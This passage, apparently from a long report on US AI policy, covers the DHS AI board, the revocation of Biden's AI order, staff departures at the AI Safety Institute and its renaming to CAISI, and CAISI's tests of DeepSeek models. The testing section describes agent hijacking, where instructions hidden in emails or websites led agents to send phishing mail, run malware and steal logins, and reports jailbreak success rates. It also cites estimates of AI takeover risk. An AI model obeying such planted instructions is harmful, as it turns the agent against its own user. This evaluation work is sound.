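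Mayorkas also hoped that wide adoption could "ward off precipitous regulation" and laws that moved too slowly for business. This seems to conflict with the framework's advice that governments use laws and regulations to advance AI standards, and with the order's plan to make some infrastructure guidelines mandatory. The positions are compatible if he objected only to hasty rules, but an executive who wanted no rules at all could have made the same argument.

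### The objections to the membership

Critics had raised the conflict of interest as soon as DHS named the board. *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes an X post by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." Thirteen of the 22 members were corporate executives, most of whom ran companies that developed AI or sold the chips and computing power it needs.

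Mayorkas told the Wall Street Journal that the executives understood the board's mission, which was "not a mission that is about business development". At the launch, he said it was important to include the developers of such a powerful technology. Goldman accepted that a board on AI in infrastructure needs input from the companies that will supply the AI.

That is a good reason to consult developers, but it doesn't explain why their chief executives needed so many of the seats. The engineers who ran their systems might have known more about how those systems fail. Executives acting in good faith can also still have a conflict of interest. But the board could not write binding rules, so Gebru's charge that executives were regulating themselves was too strong when she made it. The critics' case became stronger in November, when Mayorkas presented the voluntary guidance these executives had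 helped shape as a way to head off legislation.

The other objection was about open models. The board did not include Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, which had both released some, or Hugging Face or Databricks. "We were snubbed," wrote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, explains why the lack of open-source developers on the board could matter. A company that sells access to a closed model gains customers if the government discourages open ones, so it has an incentive to recommend against them "for safety reasons". The company might sincerely believe those reasons, but an open-source developer on the board could have questioned them, and would have had its own commercial incentive to do so.

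Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out "social media companies", according to DailyAI. That would explain the absence of Meta and X, Musk's social network, but not of Hugging Face or Databricks. He didn't apply the rule very strictly, since Alphabet owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn.

Open models had some support on the board. IBM had founded the AI Alliance with Meta in December 2023 to promote open development. DHS had used an open-source model in a trial that summarized law enforcement reports, and it liked the flexibility. Even so, some of the framework's advice suits closed models better. A company can control who has access to a model it runs on its own servers, but it mostly loses that control if it publishes the weights.

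### The end of the board

When Mayorkas released the framework, he said he hoped the board would continue under Trump, according to FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board*. On January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked the 2023 order, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees "effective immediately". In a memo quoted in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), he cited "the misuse of resources" and told departing members that they could reapply.

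A January 29 letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss people with no replacements ready. According to the letter, Congress had required some of the committees by law, including one on school safety. No law required the AI board, which Biden had created through an order that was no longer in force, and any secretary could dissolve it.

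Republicans and former officials defended the new administration's right to choose its own advisers. Much of the argument was about the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its outside members while investigating a large Chinese hack of American telephone companies. The AI board had published its main product two months earlier, so its dismissal interrupted less work.

Huffman's memo removed the AI board's members but left the board in place. The new secretary, Kristi Noem, dissolved it on March 7, according to DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). It was one of eight bodies she dissolved under a February order from Trump on reducing the federal bureaucracy. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the department said the eight had fulfilled their purpose. Another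 of the eight was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, an important channel for companies and officials to work together on cybersecurity.

Mayorkas had predicted that the framework "will endure" whatever happened to the board, and said that all the board's members supported the practices in it. He could be right, since the framework was voluntary and companies could follow it without the board. But there is no public count of the companies that adopted it, and some may have adopted it without saying so. Law firms such as Baker McKenzie and Alston & Bird explained the framework to their readers, which suggests interest in it but doesn't show that companies used it.

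Mayorkas had also called the framework "a living document" that would change with the industry. After March 2025, neither the board that had helped write it nor the partnership council existed to help revise it. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but they had started before the board existed.

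## How the order was revoked and what survived it

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Agencies had already finished most of the work the AI order asked for, and some of the rest did not depend on it.

### The legal steps

In the preamble, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. He told the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Trump also froze new regulations that day, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI,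 What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*.

Three days later Trump signed a second order, this one about AI. *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025) required three of his advisers to review the actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might conflict with a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". They were his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions as far as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could until that was done.

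Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025) says Trump's order called for reviewing and freezing any policies that came from Biden's order. The text is narrower and required agencies to act only on what the reviewers identified. Trump did not require the reviewers to publish a list, so it's hard to know what they objected to. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025.

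Trump also had to report the revocation to Congress, because Biden had used emergency powers in the part of his order on foreign customers of cloud companies. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a letter dated March 17, Trump explained that the national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, remained in effect. A president could therefore revive the cloud rules without declaring a new emergency.

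### What ended and what survived

| Status | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at once | Biden's instruction to collect reports on very large models | Lapsed on January 20, 2025, though Commerce kept its legal power to ask |
| Ended at once | The order's few remaining deadlines | Lapsed the same day |
| Suspended | Proposed rule on quarterly reports by developers | Frozen; Commerce never made it final |
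| Suspended | Proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud companies | Frozen pending review |
| Rewritten | Two budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Already complete | Reports, and NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI | Stayed available to anyone who wanted them |
| Already complete | Rule on discrimination by AI in health programs | Needed separate action to repeal |
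| Other authority | AI Safety Institute | Continued under Commerce's own powers |
| Other authority | October 2024 national security memorandum | Continued until June 2026 |
| Other authority | Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centers | Continued until July 2025 |
| Other authority | January 2025 rule on exports of chips and model weights | Commerce stopped enforcing it in May 2025 |

The Biden administration said that agencies had met their goals under the order except for a few 2025 deadlines, as the law firm Wiley reports in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Alexandra Reeve Givens, a former member of the Homeland Security board, said the order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the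 New Trump Administration Executive Order* also concludes that the repeal itself had little substantive impact.

These judgments are right about the reports, but they understate the loss of the continuing duties. Biden had told Commerce to keep collecting information from developers and updating the compute cutoffs, jobs that could never be finished. A guide from 2024 also becomes less useful if nobody revises it, because the field changes so fast.

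The institute survived because Commerce had created it under powers that predated the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the institute's staff to keep working until Trump told the department otherwise. It also expected the institute to face intense scrutiny and at least be renamed, and the institute did later become CAISI. The group was not neutral, since it had helped lead a campaign for Congress to make the institute permanent.

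The National Science Foundation's pilot program to give researchers computing power and data was more vulnerable to the revocation because Biden had started it through the order. It was due to run until January 2026, and the group expected existing projects to continue, though perhaps without new ones.

Some of the order's ideas survived for a while in a rule that the Biden administration published a week before leaving office, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful models. The rule used a compute threshold to decide which weights to control, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Because the rule rested on export-control law, revoking the 2023 order did not affect it. Commerce had to drop it separately, by telling its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues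 New Guidance*.

Trump did not reject everything Biden had done on AI. When reporters asked about Biden's week-old order on data centers, he didn't seem to know about it, but said it sounded like "something that I would like". He replaced the order six months later, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

### The platform and Vance's speech

Within weeks of the order's signing in 2023, Trump promised at a rally to repeal it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, Defense One (2024) reported. The Republican Party (2024) adopted the repeal promise in its platform the following July. In the platform's two sentences on AI, the party called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

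Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest explanation of the new policy on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers. In a passage quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), he added that the future of AI would be won by building things such as power plants, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

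The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries had joined. Britain also declined, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). A country could therefore refuse to sign while wanting more attention to dangerous AI.

Vance may also have left room for some safety rules. In *reflections on VP Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that Vance wanted to protect AI from theft and misuse and said safety couldn't be entirely thrown aside. Brundage thought Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, though he admitted this was an inference. It fits the voluntary checks on hacking ability that Trump ordered in 2026.

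### Burden on innovation

Vance argued that too much regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". This could be a good reason to revoke the order even if the existing paperwork cost companies little, because a company deciding whether to invest also has to guess what officials will demand next. Commerce had already proposed asking developers for more than Biden's order specified.

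The order's effect on the government's own use of AI is probably a better example of the burden. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, quoted in The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, warned that agencies lacked the money and administrative capacity to follow new safety rules and might nearly stop adopting AI. Those rules applied to every agency that wanted to use AI in sensitive work, while very few companies would have had to report on large models.

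Defenders of the order could point out that the administration gave little evidence of harm to companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) calls the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" but gives no cost and names no product they delayed. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale and a supporter of the new administration, called the order too long but strongly agreed with parts of it, and he declined to say what in it was harmful. Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office, argued that safeguards also help companies, because Americans distrust AI and won't adopt tools they think are unsafe.

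Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, objected more to how Biden had acted. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he said Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that issuing a 110-page order had "derailed the bipartisan momentum" for legislation. This is a fair complaint about making policy by executive order, although Trump also used executive orders to replace Biden's.

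### Protection of large firms

Vance told his audience in Paris that calls for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage. A lawyer who fills in a compliance form costs about the same at a start-up as at Google, but Google can spread the cost over far more revenue. Vance gave the example of Europe's data protection law, which he said led some small firms to block European users.

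Cruz had made the same charge against Biden's order, and some activists took it further. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* compares AI companies with Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had asked Congress for rules that the article says would have hurt his competitors. Bankman-Fried had also funded AI safety groups and invested in Anthropic. But FTX collapsed almost a year before Biden signed the order, and his investment doesn't show that Anthropic had the same plan.

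Because of its high compute cutoff, the reporting rule mostly affected the incumbents it was said to protect. Brundage shared Vance's worry about industry capture, but noted that people outside the big companies were also warning of serious risks. He added that company leaders kept raising the alarm under Trump even though they had little to gain from it.

The companies disagreed with each other at the Paris summit. OpenAI's Sam Altman said Europe needed no further restrictions, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the event a "missed opportunity" and wanted AI's risks to be central to the next one. Vance's suspicion might apply to Anthropic, but Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, agreed with Vance on this occasion.

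### Speech and ideology

The government can influence speech without banning anything. If officials publish standards for "responsible" AI, a company that wants contracts or an easier time with regulators may adjust its chatbot's answers to match. Republicans thought this was already happening. The Federalist cited a paper in which Google's researchers mentioned Biden's order in connection with responsible AI work on Gemini, a model that conservatives considered biased against white people.

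Cruz had some evidence that people in Washington used "safety" loosely. His September 2024 letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, quoted Vice President Harris at the Bletchley summit including misinformation among AI's "existential threats". It also cited an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested the government could set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes". If safety includes misinformation, an office that tests models for safety could end up judging political opinions.

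The RAND paper suggested future policy and was published six months after Biden signed the order. The order did not restrict speech, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. Its labeling provisions were partly meant to prevent impersonation and sexual deepfakes. Google's reference to the order doesn't prove that the order changed Gemini, since the company had its own responsible AI policies years earlier.

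Anyone who worried about informal pressure under Biden has reason to worry about Trump's later policy too. In July 2025 he barred agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias", according to CIO Dive. The government can decide what it wants to buy, but the ban gave companies a direct financial reason to change their models' political answers.

### Competition with China

The investor Marc Andreessen, a member of Meta's board, had warned in 2024 that the United States might "deliberately hamstring ourselves" with regulation while China pushed ahead. If the two countries are close, even a short delay could matter, and American rules do not slow Chinese laboratories. The race looked close in January 2025. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled some of the best American ones.

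Sacks defended the Action Plan in similar terms that July, saying there was a global competition to lead in AI and that the administration wanted the United States to win it.

Biden's supporters also wanted to stay ahead of China. Biden used his order to try to attract foreign AI specialists and to ask developers how they protected their models from theft, which matters a great deal if China is the main rival. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the AI Safety Institute had to be strengthened to support American leadership. When Amodei listed the risks of AI, he also listed the need for democracies to keep their lead.

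The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether safety work slows companies down. The 2023 order let them train and release models without waiting for approval, so it probably did not delay them much. The objection about delay would have been stronger against the independent reviews that RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed to the Senate.

### Whether the experts were the target

Some supporters of revocation plainly attacked the catastrophic-risk experts. The Federalist described Paul Christiano's appointment to the institute as part of an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists, and blamed their donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It also misreported his 50-50 estimate of "doom" as a chance of human extinction. Cruz named RAND, Open Philanthropy and the Horizon Institute, and noted that Jason Matheny sat on Horizon's board. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets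 the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the Paris speech as a break with groups that had tried to use earlier summits to slow or pause AI.

The Federalist tried to connect this complaint with the one about ideology by claiming that effective altruists had brought "leftist issues groups" together to control AI. Like Cruz, it treated rival groups as a single lobby.

Trump's own orders suggest different priorities. He did not mention extinction, biological weapons or effective altruism in either one. To carry out the first, he told agencies to end diversity programs. In the second, the only policies he singled out for rewriting were the budget office's memoranda, which restricted agencies' use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. These mattered more to civil rights groups than to people worried about losing control of AI. He took no action against the institute where Christiano worked,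 though he may not have got round to it.

The experts were probably a main target for Cruz and some activists, and a minor one for the White House. They still lost the only part of the order that required AI companies to report anything to the government. Voluntary testing remained, but it depended on an institute whose future neither order had settled.

The administration remained critical of Biden's order even when it adopted some similar measures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which announced Executive Order 14409, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

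## Staff departures and the renaming of the institute in 2025

Trump's first orders left open whether the AI Safety Institute would survive, and its staff remained unsure for several months. Three of its seven leaders left or announced new jobs between January 17 and February 5, 2025. Later in February, reporters expected mass dismissals at NIST to gut the institute. The dismissals were much smaller than expected, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and kept most of its testing work.

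### The first departures

Rob Reich, who was on loan from Stanford, left on January 17, the last working day before the inauguration. He later said he had seriously considered staying. But he was spending his sabbatical on the job, could not tell what would happen to the institute, and had other projects to finish before he returned to teaching.

On January 30 Brookings (2025) announced that Elham Tabassi, a civil servant for more than 25 years, would run its program on AI and emerging technology from March 10. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left on February 5, a year after her appointment. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), she said she was confident that the institute's "future is bright".

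Reich's loan always had an end date, and few people would have expected Kelly, who had come from Biden's White House staff, to stay long under Trump, so these departures were not a purge. The vacancies probably did more harm than the departures. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also left at the start of the year. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that on February 20 neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head, just when both needed someone to argue for them.

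### Absence from the Paris summit

The institute was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST, the network's members planned to discuss their work ahead of the February 2025 Paris summit at their November 2024 meeting. But the institute's staff did not go to Paris. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cites three unnamed sources, two of them close to the planning, who said the administration had cancelled the trips. Vice President Vance led the delegation, which included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office.

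The administration also cancelled plans for other officials from Commerce and Homeland Security to attend, so it may not have been singling out the institute. Still, the United States, which chaired the network, sent none of the people who did the network's technical work.

### The threatened dismissals at NIST

New federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when the government can dismiss them more easily. In early 2025 the Trump administration was cutting probationary staff across the government. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. A general cut could have nearly emptied it without anyone deciding to close it, which was what Reich feared.

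On February 19 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15 percent of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff who managed semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted" but did not say how many of its staff would be dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported only that some employees had received verbal notices, that officials had not settled the final number, and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

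Supporters of the institute objected at once. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks for trivial savings. He was probably right about the savings, since Reich remembered only 20 to 25 people at a staff retreat the previous summer. Two other supporters appealed to the administration's own goals. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China", and Alexandra Reeve Givens said that closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

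Lutnick's intentions were unclear when he took over the Commerce Department that week. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and had said he wanted a "light-touch model" based on standards. He had also promised to review the department's AI programs. In late February, Democrats on the House Science Committee and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the department about the reported layoffs, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025).

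On March 3 Commerce dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number Axios had reported. Axios (2025) found that none of the 73 were technical staff and that 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. If so, the institute's testers kept their jobs, though some of its administrators could have been among the other 31.

It isn't clear why the number fell so far. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) notes that a federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to fire people, and that the office had changed its guidance to say it wasn't ordering firings. That may have made the department more cautious. Lutnick may also have wanted to keep the scientists he had praised.

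In March Reich said that, as far as he knew, the vast majority of the staff hired under Biden were still there. A few others had left by choice, and no company had withdrawn from voluntary testing. By then he had been gone for almost two months, so he was partly relying on what former colleagues told him.

### Where the 2024 leaders went

Of the seven leaders Commerce named in 2024, only Kelly is known to have taken a job at an AI company. She became head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Tabassi went to Brookings and Reich to Stanford, where he co-directs the AI Governance Lab, according to Stanford University's *Rob Reich*.

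Adam Russell, who had joined the institute on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, returned to the University of Southern California. According to the Information Sciences Institute's *Adam Russell*, he has since been loaned under the same act to the National Science Foundation, where he leads a program called X-Labs. The biography does not give the date he left the AI Safety Institute.

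Mark Latonero stayed after the renaming. NIST's *Mark Latonero* (2022), a staff page updated in August 2025, lists him as head of international engagement at the renamed center. There is no reliable public record of whether or when Mara Campbell left, or of any later job. NIST's *Mara Quintero Campbell* (2024) still used the institute's old name when it was last updated in June 2025, after the renaming. She may already have left by then, or NIST may not have corrected the page.

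Paul Christiano, whose appointment had reportedly led NIST staff to threaten to resign, also stayed. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the center. His earlier title was head of AI safety, and no public source gives the date of the change.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also sits on the foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

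The foundation added that in his government job he would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal includes tests of Anthropic's and Google's models, which also affect OpenAI. This deals with the conflict of interest well, but the center can no longer use him for the work he was hired to do.

Christiano has become more worried since he entered government. In September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was now "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Two months later, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according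 to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His older estimate of 22 percent did not specify a date, so 10 percent for a single year is a much more urgent warning.

### Former Biden officials at Anthropic

Kelly was one of several former Biden officials who went to work for Anthropic. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, a gossip column, says she joined in March 2025. It also names Ben Buchanan, an outside adviser to the company, and Benjamin Merkel, formerly Biden's liaison to the Senate. Tarun Chhabra, who had led work on export controls at the National Security Council, became Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*.

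Two people told The Information that these hires "aggravated" Trump officials who worked on AI. In June 2025 Anthropic nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, but then promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

The complaint reached a much larger audience on March 1, 2026, two days after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared a 2024 interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden officials had planned to let two or three big companies control AI and to keep start-ups out. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, Sacks wrote, "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work," and named Anthropic as the answer.

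Amodei (2025) had already defended Anthropic's hiring in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included former senior Trump officials. Pirate Wires looked into the later careers of 35 former Biden staff members who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined the industry.

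Sacks was therefore right about at least four people but wrong to imply that they were typical. He offered no evidence that any of the four took part in the meetings Andreessen described. Biden's 2023 order also did not keep start-ups out, since it created no licenses.

Kelly's move raises a more ordinary concern than partisanship. The institute she ran signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, and about seven months later she was working for the company. Officials who hope for a job at a company have a reason to go easy on it. Kelly's institute doesn't seem to have done so, since it published embarrassing results on Claude's safeguards. But Amodei's point about hiring from both parties doesn't address this concern, which will recur as long as the government and a few companies compete for the same small group of specialists.

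### The announcement of June 3, 2025

Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description, since the institute could not regulate and had published no tests of political speech. In his next sentence, he said the center would ensure that AI systems met "our national security standards", so he was not giving up on security tests.

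A week later, NIST's acting director covered the change on a single slide in *NIST Announcements*, a presentation to the agency's outside advisers (Burkhardt, 2025). The center would stay inside NIST and work with its Information Technology Laboratory.

The table compares the tasks Commerce listed in June 2025 with those that the Biden administration had given the institute.

| Subject | The institute, 2023 to January 2025 | The center, June 2025 | Change |
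|---|---|---|---|
| Relations with companies | Main government contact for voluntary tests | Industry's main contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Weapons and hacking | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Tests for "demonstrable risks", with the same three as examples | Kept |
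| Loss of control | Tests of whether a model could act harmfully on its own or build other dangerous models | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
| Guidance | Voluntary guidance on safety and misuse | Voluntary guidance on security | Kept, with a narrower aim |
| Discrimination and privacy | Technical help for regulators | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Dropped |
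| Civil society | A senior adviser to gather its views | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Other agencies | Joint work with defense, energy, health and security agencies | Joint work with defense, energy, security and intelligence agencies | Mostly kept |
| Adversaries' models | Not a listed task | Assess their abilities, their adoption and any hidden "backdoors" | Added |
| Other countries' rules | Shared research and common approaches to testing | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Added |
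| International standards | Help to develop them | Ensure American "dominance" of them | Changed |

Several of the dropped tasks had meant little in practice. The institute's leaders had already left discrimination and privacy out of their May 2024 strategy. Reich had been responsible for bringing in civil society, as NIST's *Robert Reich* describes, and he had left.

The omission of loss of control mattered most to catastrophic-risk experts. The word "demonstrable" could also count against work on it, because it is easier to show by testing that a model writes working attack code than that it would escape from its developers. But Commerce had introduced its three examples with "such as", so the center could still study other dangers. Biden's national security memorandum, which covered harmful independent action, was also still in force.

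The center began working on foreign models because the field had changed. When the Biden administration set up the institute, the leading models were American and their developers could give the government access. By June 2025 anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1. The center could test such a model without the developer's consent, and it soon did so.

### A change of purpose or a safer name

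In an opinion article that Harvard's Kennedy School republished in part, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name was "no accident". He saw a choice between a vision of AI governance that emphasized long-term risks and public accountability and one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. Lutnick would probably have agreed that he was making this choice, but he would not have shared Carvao's worry about it.

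Carvao overstates how much the old institute differed from the renamed one. The old institute's agreements with companies did not require it to tell the public about its tests. It had also promised to help the United States compete. When Commerce named her in February 2024, Tabassi said the institute would "advance American leadership globally in responsible AI innovations", according to NIST.

Carson took the opposite view and welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", ARI reported. He pointed to the center's work on security flaws, model evaluation, and the risks of both American and foreign models. His group wanted the institute to survive, so it had a reason to stress continuity and stay on good terms with Lutnick, but the list of tasks mostly supports his view. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* also reported that guidance and testing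 would continue, but under a lighter approach to regulation.

Reich had made a similar argument in March about Britain, which had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit. He thought the difference was mostly branding. He also believed the American institute's narrow focus on national security would help it survive, because the Trump administration had as much reason as Biden's to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

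In the same talk, Reich described an earlier change in vocabulary. Around 2015, he said, people who worried about AI mostly talked about "existential risk", which did not get far in Washington. They then began to talk about catastrophic risk and to show national security officials how a model could help with biological weapons. "And it worked," he said. Reich was reporting what he had seen without endorsing it, and he could not name anyone who had planned it. If he was right, the 2025 renaming continued a process the experts had started themselves, in which each new label made their work easier to defend but left less room for the fear many of them had begun with.

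Carson's reading fits the tests better, and Carvao's fits the international work. Latonero kept his title through the change, but under Biden his job was to help countries agree on how to test AI, whereas Lutnick's list of the center's tasks included opposing other countries' rules.

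## What the renamed center tests

The center has continued to test whether models can help with hacking or biological misuse, but since June 2025 every model it is known to have publicly evaluated has been Chinese, with American models included only for comparison. This is partly what the White House asked for. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to study China's frontier models and publish evaluations of them. Lutnick had already included the broader job of assessing rival systems in his June list for the center.

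The plan also required NIST and the center to work with industry to include AI in the standards and methods of incident response teams, the specialists who deal with failures and break-ins, according to *AI Incident Management*, a workshop presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026). The center also has an Applied Systems team, which works on the science of measuring AI, according to NIST.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

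On September 30, 2025, the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other agencies. The gap between the American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1.

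The most striking result concerned agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, a website or other material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The danger is hard to judge because NIST announced the ratio without the underlying rates. Success rates of 1 and 12 percent would give the same ratio as 5 and 60 percent.

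Hijacking mostly endangers the agent's own user, so it is closer to an ordinary computer security problem than to a catastrophic risk. The jailbreak results are more relevant to severe misuse. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The center also tested models' answers to political questions, which Biden's institute had not done. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, on a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading responses that echoed the Chinese Communist Party. According to NIST, the center later gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a "CCP alignment score".

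### How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To get a single figure from nine tests, the center borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the two determine how likely the model is to succeed:

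chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The center computes the scores that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance. To date V4 Pro's ability, the center found an American model with a similar score, GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier.

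The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied by subject. V4 Pro got 96 or 97 percent on each of three mathematics contests, almost the same as GPT-5.5, but it got 46 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 got 79 percent. The center weighted the five subjects equally in its single score, and a different weighting would have produced a different lag.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The center attributed the difference to the choice of benchmarks, because the model did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out, including one the center had never made public. A developer can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen, so the center's estimate is probably better. But the center did not report any tests of V4 Pro's safeguards, so the evaluation is more useful for judging competition with China than for judging the risk of misuse.

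### The open models of summer 2026

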